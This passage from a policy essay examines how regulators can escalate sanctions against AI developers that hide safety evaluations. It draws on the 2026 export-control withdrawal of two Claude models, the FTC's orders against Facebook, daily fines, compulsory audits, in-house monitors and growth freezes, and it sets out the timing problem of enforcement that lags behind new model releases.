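The harshest measure so far came from the US Commerce Department, which had no AI safety law to enforce. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Three days later the department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could be sure of complying only by switching the models off for everyone. The models returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

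The public account includes no breach of a safety rule. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a potential jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. It objected that the reported technique involved minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The government may have had classified reasons that would make its decision look better.

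The episode shows that a government will take a leading developer's best models off the market within days. That makes the threat of withdrawal as a last resort more believable. But a threat encourages compliance only if complying makes the sanction less likely. If a developer with a perfect record and one that hid five evaluations face the same risk of withdrawal, the threat gives neither a reason to behave better. It could even discourage developers from reporting jailbreaks, because a report might lead to the loss of their newest model.

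Ten days before the withdrawal, the president had signed an executive order offering developers a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to their models. The federal government took no public step between this invitation and the complete withdrawal. It could have asked for a fix by a deadline, or for tighter limits on cybersecurity requests, and left the rest of the model available. With either, customers would have lost less and Anthropic would have had a clear way to avoid a complete withdrawal.

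### Facebook's two orders

The FTC's dealings with Facebook show how a regulator can escalate against a single powerful company. In 2011 the agency alleged that Facebook had told users they could keep information private and then shared it. The settlement, which became final in August 2012, carried no fine, since the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception. It required Facebook to run a privacy programme and hire an outside assessor every two years for 20 years, and any breach of these terms could bring a fine.

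In 2018 journalists and a former employee of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, revealed that the firm had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. PwC, which assessed Facebook's privacy controls, had judged them effective in a report covering the two years to February 2017. The FTC investigated for about 16 months and in July 2019 announced a $5 billion penalty for breaches of the 2012 order.

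That is a far steeper rise than New York's move from $1 million to $3 million. The penalty was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue, three times the share the EU could take under the AI Act. Yet Facebook's share price rose when news of the settlement broke. Two of the five commissioners voted against it, and one of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it left the company's business model intact.

The 2019 settlement also created a privacy committee on Facebook's board, strengthened the assessor's role and required Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, to certify compliance personally. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had breached this order too. The agency proposed to bar Meta from profiting from the data of users under 18, and from launching new products until the assessor confirmed that its privacy programme complied. Meta contested the proposal.

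Facebook's case shows that a large second penalty is politically possible and that a company can treat even $5 billion as a cost it can bear, but one company's history can't show how Facebook would have behaved without the orders. The first order's audits didn't reveal the problem, and almost seven years passed between the two orders. If the FTC's current inquiry ends in a similar order, OpenAI or Anthropic might pay nothing at first but face a heavy fine for the next misleading statement about safety.

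### Between a warning and a withdrawal

Sanctions in the middle of the range, such as daily fines, are easier to use because they hurt fewer bystanders. The AI Act's article on fines doesn't provide for daily fines, but the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, allows them at up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion, that would be about $2.7 million a day. If the developer were earning $50 million a year from a weakened filter, or about $137,000 a day, it would restore the filter almost as soon as the fine began. However, the regulator can't impose a daily fine for a breach it hasn't found.

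A compulsory audit after a first breach is more useful against the hidden evaluation because it makes the next breach easier to find, which a higher fine does not. Suppose the regulator orders two years of deeper audits, which raise the chance of noticing another hidden result from 5% to 50%. With the earlier guesses for proof and sanction, the overall chance that the breach is noticed, proved and sanctioned rises from 2% to 20%, and the fine needed to deter a $50 million breach falls from $2.5 billion to $250 million.

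A monitor goes further by staying inside the company. After Volkswagen pleaded guilty over its emissions software in 2017, it had to accept an outside monitor for three years. An AI monitor could attend release decisions and read test logs as staff created them. Martino Lena (2026) reports in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers, but warns that access alone isn't enough, because developers still decide what counts as safe and when to stop testing. A monitor who accepted those decisions might not recognize a breach when a developer stopped testing too early.

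Regulators can also restrict a company's growth without closing it. In 2018 the US Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it fixed the management failures behind a series of scandals. The bank kept serving its customers, and the Federal Reserve lifted the cap only in 2025. A regulator could similarly let an AI developer that hid an evaluation keep selling its current models but bar it from releasing a more capable one. Customers would lose little at first, but the developer would lose the time it had tried to gain on its rivals.

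To deter a breach that saves the developer a one-month delay, such a freeze must last longer than one month divided by the probability of detection, assuming each month of delay harms the developer equally. That threshold is five months if the probability is 20%, but over four years if it is 2%, and no regulator is likely to impose a freeze that long. The freeze could be shorter if each further month hurts the developer more than the last, as it probably would in a race.

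The US Senate draft of September 2026 concentrates on the strongest sanctions, with its power to block unsafe models. Officials might be more willing to use the 72-hour emergency halt that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes, because a short halt does less damage if they are wrong.

### Nine months for each step

Even if developers believe the Commission would restrict a model as a last resort, the restriction may come too late. Suppose the Commission discovers a breach on the day a developer releases a model. It requests information, then evaluates the model, then restricts it, and each step takes nine months. If the developer releases a new model every three months, it will have released nine more by the time the restriction is in place.

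| Length of each step | Third step begins | New models by then | Third step ends | New models by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | Month 18 | 6 | Month 27 | 9 |
| 3 months | Month 6 | 2 | Month 9 | 3 |
| 1 month | Month 2 | 0 | Month 3 | 1 |

At nine months per step, the sixth new model comes out on the day the third step begins, and the ninth on the day the restriction takes effect. By then, few customers would still be using the model the Commission set out to restrict. If the developer gains $50 million by repeating the breach with every release, it will have gained $500 million from ten models. A single fine at the EU's $600 million maximum would exceed that, but a fine of half the maximum would not.

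The Commission doesn't have to take the steps in order, and it could move much faster in an emergency. The nine-month figure is also invented, though not absurd. The FTC reached a settlement with Facebook 16 months after opening its investigation. More than four months passed between OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures in July and Bloomberg's report that formal investigations were near.

Escalation could keep pace with new releases if it followed the company instead of the model. A developer caught hiding an evaluation of one model would face closer scrutiny of the next, and the regulator wouldn't start over with a friendly letter at each release. The regulator could also forbid new releases until it finished its current enforcement step. Delay would cost the developer money, so its lawyers would have less reason to spend months disputing each question.

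That rule would harm an innocent company, which could miss three releases while a slow regulator completed one nine-month step. The Commission could reduce the harm by stopping releases only after sending the developer its preliminary findings, and by letting the ban lapse if the Commission missed its deadline for a decision.
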